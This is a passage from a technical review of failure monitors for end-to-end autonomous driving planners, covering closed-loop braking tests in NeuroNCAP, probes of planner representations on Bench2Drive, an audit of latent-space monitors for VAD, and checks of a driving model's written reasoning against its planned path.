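| Not flagged | 50 | 989,901 | 989,951 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 50 of the 10,049 alarms are correct, so precision is about 0.5%. If 8.09% of frames were positive, as under RiskMonitor's label, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of 81%. AUROC would be the same in both cases, because it doesn't depend on how common failures are.

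If one frame in 10,000 is a failure, half of the alarms would be correct only if the false-positive rate fell to about 0.005%, or one frame in 20,000, with no loss of recall. At two frames a second, that is one false alarm every 2.8 hours of driving.

### Braking on an alarm in NeuroNCAP

Xiong and colleagues also tested RiskMonitor in closed loop using NeuroNCAP, a simulator that lets the planner drive through nuScenes recordings by generating realistic camera images. For NeuroNCAP, Ljungbergh and colleagues removed the other moving road users from each scene and inserted one car, placed so that the planner's car would hit it after about four seconds if neither changed course or speed. The inserted car follows a fixed path and doesn't react to the planner's car.

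When the car braked in response to RiskMonitor's alarms, UniAD's collision rate fell from 63.9% to 23.7%, a 63% reduction. The rate counts collisions that happen in the simulator, not planned paths that come too close to another road user.

The benefit of braking depends on the type of scenario. NeuroNCAP has three:

| Scenario | Can braking alone prevent the crash? | UniAD's collision rate without RiskMonitor | Collision rate with the corridor rule |
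|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary car in the lane | Yes | 34.8% | 9.6% |
| Oncoming car in the lane | No, it only lowers the impact speed | 92.4% | 100% |
| Car crossing from the side | Yes | 78.8% | 100% |

These rates come from Ljungbergh and colleagues, who ran UniAD with its final optimisation step. Their average was 68.7%, close to the 63.9% that Xiong and colleagues started from. Under the corridor rule, the car brakes if an object is within 2 metres either side of its course and less than two seconds ahead.

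The planner's car starts 40 metres from the stationary car, travelling at 10 metres per second. Firm braking at 6 metres per second squared stops it in about 8 metres, so an alarm at any point in the first three seconds would be early enough. Even a fairly slow monitor could therefore prevent the crash.

A crossing car requires an earlier warning because it may enter the corridor just before the collision. This probably explains why the corridor rule failed in every side scenario. A monitor that compares predicted paths can react while the other car is still outside the lane, and RiskMonitor's result suggests that it did. If braking had failed in every frontal and side run, the average collision rate over the three types would have been at least 67%, even with no crashes into stationary cars. The observed rate was 23.7%, so braking must have prevented many crashes in these harder scenarios.

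Braking for an oncoming car can make a crash less severe even if it doesn't prevent it. NeuroNCAP gives five points for avoiding the crash and up to four for lowering the impact speed. With the corridor rule, the car crashed in every frontal run but scored 1.80 points on average, which corresponds to an impact speed about 45% lower than if it hadn't reacted. The collision rate doesn't show this benefit. To avoid the crash, the car has to steer, and a monitor that outputs only a danger score doesn't indicate which way.

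Steering automatically has its own risks. UniAD's final optimisation step moves each planned position away from areas it predicts will be occupied, without accounting for the whole path. This step reduced the rate of crashes into stationary cars from 87.8% to 34.8%, but Ljungbergh and colleagues saw it sometimes steer into the other car and accelerate just before impact.

Dropout uncertainty predicted collisions in NeuroNCAP no better than chance. Ljungbergh and colleagues observed that UniAD's planning network hardly reacted to the inserted cars, so the plans sampled with dropout may all have continued straight ahead.

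### How unfamiliar the scenarios are

Ljungbergh and colleagues attribute the planners' crashes to distribution shift, because nuScenes contains ordinary driving and the inserted cars create emergencies. RiskMonitor's success in NeuroNCAP therefore shows that a monitor can still be useful in situations the planner's training did not prepare it to handle safely.

But the scenes are only partly unfamiliar, because they all come from 14 nuScenes sequences with the same cameras and similar streets. Each scenario runs 100 times with small changes to the inserted car's position, angle and speed, so the runs are far from independent. A monitor could handle every variation of one junction and still fail at another. The simulator also can't show pedestrians moving realistically or reproduce rain accurately, and its simple vehicle model ignores friction and delays. On a wet road, the car would need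 an earlier alarm to stop in time.

### The cost of needless braking

NeuroNCAP can't measure how often a monitor would brake for no reason, because every scenario starts with the car heading for a collision. A monitor that always raised an alarm would stop the car at the start of each run, avoiding every stationary car and probably most crossing ones. It might match RiskMonitor's collision rate without predicting anything, even though it would never let the car move in everyday traffic.

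*Dual Stress* (2026) reports a similar test of a monitor for a navigation controller. Braking fully as soon as the alarm went off prevented 82 of 85 simulated collisions. As the paper notes, this test also lacks a control that applies the same braking at times without an alarm. SafeDAgger's handover tests lacked a similar control.

Measuring how often a system brakes needlessly requires many harmless situations. The trials of the corridor-based emergency brake with crossing traffic included 71,497 that would have ended safely without braking, and the system braked in 799 of them, or 1.12%. In the trials with a braking car ahead, it missed 75 of 140,292 avoidable collisions, but only 18 trials were harmless. It braked in four of those, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 6% to 48%.

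HUGSIM accounts for needless braking in another way. Its easiest scenarios contain no inserted car, and it multiplies the driving score by the share of the route the car completes. A car that stops halfway gets at most half the points, even if it never hits anything. Look tested 16 conventional planners on UniAD's perception, and all of them collided less often per step than UniAD's own planner. Only two also completed more of the route, while the other 14 drove more slowly and covered less of it. Seven of the 16 had a lower overall score than UniAD.

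Braking can also cause a crash. In one of Look's examples, another car steers towards the planner's car. UniAD accelerates and avoids it, but the slower conventional planner doesn't. Sudden braking in traffic can also lead to a rear-end collision, which NeuroNCAP can't reproduce because the inserted car is the only other moving vehicle in the scene.

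## Do a planner's internal representations help to predict its failures?

Reading a planner's internal representation requires access to its software and ties the monitor to one version of one planner. This is worthwhile only if the representation adds information to what is visible from outside, such as the car's speed and the path it plans to take. Xiong and colleagues found that RiskMonitor worked better with tokens and predicted paths than with tokens alone, but they did not train a monitor on the paths alone, so their results don't isolate what the tokens contribute. Two studies from autumn 2026 address the question more directly, but they suggest different answers.

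### The Structured Representation Probe

A probe is a simple model trained to extract one fact from a larger network's internal numbers. Liang and colleagues designed the Structured Representation Probe for planners that keep separate tokens for other road users, the car itself, and map elements such as lanes and stop lines. The car's own tokens encode its current motion and its planned next actions. As with RiskMonitor, the planner's weights stay frozen.

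The probe first gives each token a danger score, which is a weighted sum of the token's numbers. For token $n$ of kind $s$, with its numbers $x_n$ rescaled to a common range, the score is

$$\ell_n=w_s\cdot x_n+b_s$$

Each of the three kinds has its own weights $w_s$ and offset $b_s$. If all of UniAD's tokens have 256 numbers, there are 3 × 257 = 771 values to learn, which is consistent with the roughly 800 that Liang and colleagues report.

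A scene can produce hundreds of token scores, and the probe has to combine them into a single warning $r$ between 0 and 1:

$$g=\tau\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\exp(\ell_n/\tau)\right),\qquad r=\frac{1}{1+e^{-g}}$$

$N$ is the number of tokens of all kinds, and $\tau$, set to 1, controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. Suppose 99 tokens score −3 and one, for a pedestrian stepping off the kerb, scores 4. A plain average would give a warning of 0.05, because the 99 low scores outweigh the pedestrian's. Taking only the maximum would give 0.98, and the formula gives 0.37. Dividing by $N$ keeps the warning from rising merely because a street is crowded. If every token appeared twice, the warning would be the same. In practice the choice made little difference. On the planner DriveTransformer, average precision was 0.261 with this formula and 0.251 with a plain average.

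A frame's label is positive if a failure happens within the next two seconds. Failures are collisions, running a red light or stop sign, and leaving the planned route. The planner was driving when these failures occurred, so a positive label marks a real failure in the simulator, unlike many of RiskMonitor's positive labels.

During training, three extra outputs separately predict collisions with vehicles or pedestrians, collisions with fixed objects, and broken rules. They improve the weights the alarm uses but don't affect the alarm directly. Without them, the AUROC on DriveTransformer fell from 0.833 to 0.793.

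### Results on Bench2Drive

Bench2Drive is a set of 220 routes in the CARLA simulator, each built around one difficult situation. Liang and colleagues used 132 routes for training, 44 for choosing settings and 44 for testing. They compared the probe with three monitors that use the planner's outputs. Of these three, temporal consistency had the highest AUROC. It measures how much the planned path and the controls change from moment to moment.

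| Planner | Monitor | AUROC | Average precision | Failures caught | Mean lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | Probe | 0.833 | 0.261 | 49.7% | 0.70 s |
| DriveTransformer | Temporal consistency | 0.715 | 0.127 | 50.5% | 0.63 s |
| UniAD | Probe | 0.868 | 0.339 | 72.5% | 1.12 s |
| UniAD | Temporal consistency | 0.751 | 0.167 | 57.3% | 0.77 s |
| VAD | Probe | 0.853 | 0.320 | 71.3% | 1.23 s |
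| VAD | Temporal consistency | 0.810 | 0.131 | 72.3% | 1.16 s |

The last two columns use a threshold that raises an alarm on at most 5% of safe frames, and a missed failure counts as a lead time of zero. Among the failures the probe caught, the average lead time was 1.4 to 1.7 seconds.

The probe ranked frames better than the simple measure of changing plans on all three planners, but it caught clearly more failures only on UniAD. On the other two planners, both methods caught about the same number.

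At 20 frames a second, a false-positive rate of 5% produces an average of one false alarm frame per second of safe driving, or 3,600 an hour. These frames usually come in runs, so a driver would notice fewer separate alarms. If each run lasted one second, there would still be three runs a minute. Each would have to last six seconds for there to be only one every two minutes, as in RiskMonitor's test.

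The columns for failures caught and lead time are also easier to do well on than they look. Suppose an alarm ignored the road completely and sounded in a random 5% of frames. Each failure has 40 frames in the two seconds before it, so the chance of at least one alarm there would be

$$1-0.95^{40}=87\%$$

This useless alarm would have a mean lead time of 1.17 seconds. It would catch more failures than the probe did on any planner and warn earlier on two of the three. Real monitors raise alarms in longer runs, which weakens the effect but does not remove it. On DriveTransformer and UniAD, rival monitors with AUROCs between 0.496 and 0.520, about the level of guessing, still caught 32% to 49% of failures. The AUROC and average precision are therefore much better evidence for the probe than the share of failures it caught.

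Computing the warning takes 0.2% to 2.7% of the planner's running time. For UniAD, 0.2% was 1.89 milliseconds, which implies that the planner took about 0.95 seconds per step on the graphics processor used. A simulator can pause until the planner finishes, but a real car would keep moving, so most of UniAD's 1.12 seconds of warning would be gone before the alarm sounded unless the planner ran much faster.

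### New routes with the old thresholds

Liang and colleagues chose each threshold in the table above on the test routes, which nobody can do for a road the car hasn't driven yet. They therefore also fixed the thresholds on the 44 routes for choosing settings and applied them unchanged to two new sets: 220 routes from a later release of Bench2Drive and 20 from Leaderboard 2.0, another CARLA benchmark.

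| Routes | Planner | False-positive rate | Failures caught | Mean lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Bench2Drive | DriveTransformer | 6.4% | 72.3% | 1.16 s |
| New Bench2Drive | UniAD | 5.5% | 71.9% | 1.18 s |
| New Bench2Drive | VAD | 2.7% | 69.0% | 1.07 s |
| Leaderboard 2.0 | DriveTransformer | 2.9% | 68.4% | 1.08 s |
| Leaderboard 2.0 | UniAD | 5.6% | 50.0% | 0.73 s |
| Leaderboard 2.0 | VAD | 2.8% | 64.7% | 1.16 s |

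The false-positive rates stayed fairly close to the intended 5%, and the AUROC was between 0.77 and 0.92 across both sets. This is a good result, and few of the monitors in earlier sections have passed a comparable test. But the test conditions were only partly new, because the simulator and the planners stayed the same. The Leaderboard figures are also imprecise, because each route can contribute at most one failure. UniAD's 50% therefore comes from 20 failures or fewer, and the true share could be between about 27% and 73%.

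### How much comes from the car's own state

Liang and colleagues retrained the probe on DriveTransformer with some kinds of token left out.

| Tokens used | AUROC | Failures caught | Mean lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three kinds | 0.833 | 49.7% | 0.70 s |
| Without other road users | 0.813 | 50.6% | 0.71 s |
| Without the map | 0.821 | 48.5% | 0.68 s |
| Without the car itself | 0.784 | 31.0% | 0.50 s |
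| Only the car itself | 0.795 | 49.5% | 0.70 s |
| Only other road users | 0.812 | 39.4% | 0.56 s |

Leaving out the car's own tokens hurt the probe's performance most, and a probe using only those tokens gave the same lead time as the full probe. A second test removed tokens from the trained probe's input without retraining the probe. On the new Bench2Drive routes, removing the car's own tokens cut the AUROC from 0.807 to 0.716, while removing the map tokens hardly changed it.

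Used alone, the tokens for other road users ranked frames slightly better than the tokens for the planner's own car. However, DriveTransformer's tokens exchange information at every stage of the network, so a token for another vehicle may also encode the speed of the planner's own car.

Much of what the car's own tokens encode is available without looking inside the planner, since any car can measure its speed and every planner outputs its path. Liang and colleagues did not train a monitor on that information. The three monitors they compared with the probe are formulas applied to the planner's outputs, and the paper describes no training on recorded failures for any of them. The probe had both internal access and thousands of labelled examples, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

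Speed alone could go a long way on this benchmark. Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026), in *Comfortably Stuck*, reran eight driving models on Bench2Drive and found that UniAD and VAD stood still for 46% and 48% of the time. A stationary car seldom runs a red light or hits anything. Suppose the car is standing still in 46% of safe frames and never just before a failure. A monitor that checked only whether the car was moving would then have an AUROC of

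$$0.46+\frac{0.54}{2}=0.73$$

That is close to temporal consistency's result on UniAD. Nobody has run this check on the probe's data, and the runs by Aghajanzadeh and colleagues used a corrected version of the benchmark, so the real figure could be higher or lower.

They also found that Bench2Drive's default controller sometimes replaces the planner's steering with an angle towards the next point on the route. In some scenarios, it does this in more than half of all frames. When they switched this off on ten routes, UniAD's driving score fell from 53.4 to 19.8, while VAD's hardly changed. If Liang and colleagues used the default controller, some of UniAD's failures, and its avoidance of many others, were partly due to the controller.

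### An audit of monitors for VAD

*Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) makes the comparison missing from the probe study, using VAD on the nuScenes recordings. Its main label marks a frame as a failure if VAD's planned path averages more than 2 metres from the human's over the next three seconds, or if it hits another road user where the human's path did not. By this definition, 31.4% of the 5,119 test frames were failures.

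They first tried novelty scores, fitting a statistical model to VAD's internal features on training frames and scoring each test frame by how improbable its features were. The AUROC was 0.500 for features from the front camera and 0.526 for those from VAD's overhead map of the scene, so novelty was practically useless on test frames that resemble the training frames.

Next they trained a small network on the 512 numbers from which VAD computes its path. They trained a second network of the same kind on 24 numbers that are visible from outside VAD: nine for the car's own state, such as its speed, three for the driving command (left, right or straight on) and twelve for the planned path. A third network received all 536 numbers. The table gives each network's AUROC for several definitions of failure.

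| Failure | Internal representation | State, command and path | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path error over 2 m, or a collision | 0.844 | 0.900 | 0.890 |
| Path error over 2 m | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
| Over 1 m to one side after 3 s | 0.875 | 0.909 | 0.903 |
| Final direction off by over 10° | 0.910 | 0.922 | 0.925 |
| Under 1 m from another road user | 0.705 | 0.703 | |
| Path touches the edge of the road | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |

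The internal representation predicted failure well, but the 24 visible numbers predicted it better in every row except one, where the two tied. When Advani and colleagues added the internal representation to those numbers, they never found an improvement they could distinguish from chance.

Whether the planner's internal representations seemed useful depended on which monitor the internal one was compared with. For the first label, the internal monitor had an AUROC of 0.844, higher than a monitor that used the car's state and the command (0.753) or one that used the path and the command (0.815). If Advani and colleagues had stopped at either comparison, they would have concluded that looking inside the planner was worthwhile. But a monitor that combined state and path reached 0.900.

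### Why the visible numbers do so well

Part of the reason is how the label is calculated. The path error is an average over six points between half a second and three seconds ahead, with a mean time of 1.75 seconds. If the planner and the human follow the same line at different constant speeds, the error exceeds 2 metres once their speeds differ by more than 1.14 metres a second. That is a difference of 8% at 15 metres a second and 38% at 3 metres a second. In fast driving, small percentage differences in speed are therefore enough to produce "failures", and a monitor can predict many of them from the speed and the length of the planned path, without any information about the traffic. Disagreements about speed and timing were very common. After three seconds, 79% of the paths were more than a metre too far ahead or behind, while 31.5% were more than a metre to one side.

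Researchers had already found that planners can score well on nuScenes by relying on the car's own motion. In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) gave a small network only the car's past movement, and it performed as well as planners that used camera images. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) reports that when planners receive the car's speed, acceleration and turning angle, the path they produce depends mainly on those numbers.

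Advani and colleagues anticipated this objection and included two failures that depend on information missing from the visible numbers. Predicting whether a path comes within a metre of another road user requires information about where the others will be, and predicting whether it touches the edge of the road requires the map. The planner's internals should have helped most with these two failures, but they predicted them no better than the visible numbers did.

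The result for other road users is less convincing than the rest, because both monitors did poorly. Advani and colleagues also tried a network that used VAD's tokens for the 32 road users with the highest confidence scores, and its AUROC was 0.697. The version of RiskMonitor that uses only tokens reached 0.851 on the same planner and dataset. The labels differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a gap that wide suggests that VAD's tokens contain more information about nearby traffic than the audit's networks extracted.

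The audit shows an engineer what to expect from a simple monitor, but it doesn't prove that the planner's internals contain no further useful information. VAD computes its path from the 512 numbers, so in principle those numbers and the command contain all the information in the path. The internal monitor did worse than the one using the visible numbers partly because a small network has to learn how to turn 512 numbers into a path, while the other monitor receives the path directly. The combined monitor had strictly more information but did slightly worse in most rows, probably because 512 extra inputs make it easier to overfit the training data.

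Advani and colleagues tried one other way of combining the two sources, in which a second network corrects the errors of the first, and again found no clear gain. They also repeated the audit on LaneSegNet, a network that maps lanes from camera images. Its internal monitor had an AUROC of 0.780, a monitor on the finished map had 0.825, and the combination had 0.811. The 95% interval for the change from the map monitor to the combination ran from a loss of 0.035 to a gain of 0.008, so any benefit from internal access was probably very small with that method of combining them.

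### Recognising turns instead of errors

The row for the final direction shows how a high AUROC can mislead. The monitor that used the internal representation scored 0.910, but a monitor that received only the driving command, with no information about the scene or the plan, scored 0.795.

The command works because errors of direction are rare on straight roads and common in turns. Take 1,000 invented frames:

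| Command | Frames | Direction off by more than 10° |
|---|---|---|
| Straight on | 800 | 20 |
| Turn | 200 | 80 |

A monitor that gives every turn the same high score and everything else a low one has an AUROC of 0.83 on these frames. But its AUROC on the 200 turns alone is 0.5, because it doesn't separate the 80 that will go wrong from the 120 that won't.

The real monitors behaved similarly. On sharply curved paths, where most direction errors occur, all of them performed close to chance. The pattern was milder for sideways errors, which rose from 25% of frames on nearly straight paths to 53% on sharply curved ones, where the best monitor's AUROC was only about 0.70.

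The probe on Bench2Drive may be recognising situations rather than predicting failures, just as Kuhn's monitors may have learned to recognise slow city driving. Every Bench2Drive route contains one staged difficulty, so a probe could score well by recognising that the difficulty has begun, even if it couldn't tell whether the planner would cope with it. Liang and colleagues report results by type of failure, but they don't compare failures with successes in the same situation.

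### The experiment that would decide

| | Probe | Audit |
|---|---|---|
| Who drives | The planner, in a simulator | A human, in recordings |
| Failures | Collisions, broken rules, leaving the route | Mostly distance from the human's path |
| Trained monitor on the car's own state and plan | Not tested | Better than the internal monitor for most failures |
| New routes with fixed thresholds | Tested | Not tested |

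The two sets of results are compatible. Internal representations can predict real failures, as Liang and colleagues found, and still be unnecessary for predicting path errors, as Advani and colleagues found. It is still an open question whether they are also unnecessary when the planner drives and the failures are crashes.

A planner's internal representations might help to predict crashes, because a crash often depends on what another road user does, and the car's own speed and path give little information about that. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found that UniAD's planning makes little use of what it perceives, as did Ljungbergh and colleagues in their crash tests. UniAD's tokens for other road users could therefore contain signs of a coming crash that don't affect its plan. But UniAD also outputs the positions and predicted paths of the road users it detects, and a monitor could use those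 without reading the tokens.

A decisive test would compare three monitors trained on failures from the same closed-loop drives. The first would receive the car's state, the command and the recent planned paths. The second would also receive the planner's list of other road users and their predicted paths. The third would receive all of these inputs plus the planner's internal tokens. If the third did no better than the second on new routes, the monitor would not need the internal tokens.

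The controller should not overrule the planner's steering. The analysis should compare the monitors separately for moving cars, for turns and for each type of staged difficulty, so that no monitor can outperform the others just by recognising the situation. Estimates of statistical error should treat each route, not each frame, as one observation. The 44 original test routes would probably be too few to detect a small gain, but the 220 new ones might be enough.

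Much of this would take little extra work. Liang and colleagues already needed the planned paths and controls to compute temporal consistency, so the first monitor might only require training one more small network on existing records, with no new driving.

Tests of this kind on language models have had mixed results. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) predicts when a language model is susceptible to misleading shortcuts in physics questions. Adding the model's internal representations to a monitor that used everything else raised the AUROC from 0.705 to 0.772, but the 95% interval for the gain, −0.001 to 0.137, includes zero. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), which examines failures of AI agents, a score based on internal activity reached 0.787 and beat monitors that used the text and structure of the agents' runs. The answer evidently depends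 on the task, which is a reason to test driving planners directly.

### Checking the path against the model's written reasoning

Some recent driving models also produce a sentence of reasoning with each path, for example that the car should change lanes because the vehicle ahead is slow. A monitor can compare this reasoning with the path without access to the model's internals. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) tested this idea on Alpamayo 1.5, an open vision-language-action model from NVIDIA that plans 6.4 seconds ahead.

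They collected 150 samples of reasoning, each paired with a path, from simulated drives and first judged the reasoning by hand. A third of it was unreliable. In most of those cases, the text described something that wasn't there, such as a vehicle ahead when that vehicle was in the next lane. Reasoning about following another car was reliable in 40 of 52 cases, but reasoning about lane changes was reliable in only 16 of 42.

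In 26 of the 100 pairs with reliable reasoning, the path did not match the text. Yu and colleagues built monitors to detect these mismatches. The better monitors give the text and the path to a second AI model, the judge, which rates how well they match on a scale of 1 to 5. A score of 1 or 2 raises an alarm.

The judges did better when they were given lane positions. In one case, the text described a slight move to the left, but the path ended 6.6 metres to the right of the car's initial heading because the road curved right. Relative to its lane, the car moved from 0.96 metres right of the centre to 0.54 metres left of it, matching the text. Lane positions raised the four judges' F1 scores, which weight precision and recall equally, from between 0.56 and 0.62 to between 0.65 and 0.82. The best judge had 84% precision and 81% recall.

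A path that doesn't match the text isn't necessarily dangerous. Yu and colleagues manually judged nine of the 100 paths unsafe, and seven of those nine were mismatches. They compared the monitors with SelfOracle and with a simple rule that raises an alarm if another road user is within the area the car could reach in two seconds.

| Monitor | Unsafe paths flagged, of 9 | False alarms on 91 safe paths |
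|---|---|---|
| Text against path, most accurate judge | 7 | 18 |
| Text against path, fastest judge | 7 | 38 |
| Two-second rule | 4 | 33 |
| SelfOracle, better version | 3 | 16 |

Nine unsafe paths are very few, so Yu and colleagues added 15 more from hazardous scenes. The monitors with lane positions flagged seven to ten of these, depending on the judge. Even with the most accurate judge, only 7 of the 25 alarms on the original 100 pairs were for unsafe paths. Most mismatches are harmless, such as when the text describes a stop but the car only slows down.

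Speed is another obstacle. The model produces ten plans a second. The fastest judge barely kept up, at about 0.1 seconds per plan, and it raised the most false alarms. A more accurate one took 3.75 seconds. Requiring two alarms in a row raised a slower judge's precision from 58% to 88% but lowered its recall from 88% to 60%.

All of these results come from recorded pairs, and no alarm changed how the car drove. Yu and colleagues also removed the unreliable reasoning by hand before testing the monitors, which a car on the road would have to do automatically. One of the removed texts proposed moving left to overtake while a car was approaching in the opposite lane. Even a perfect consistency check would not flag a path that followed this text, because the path and text would match.
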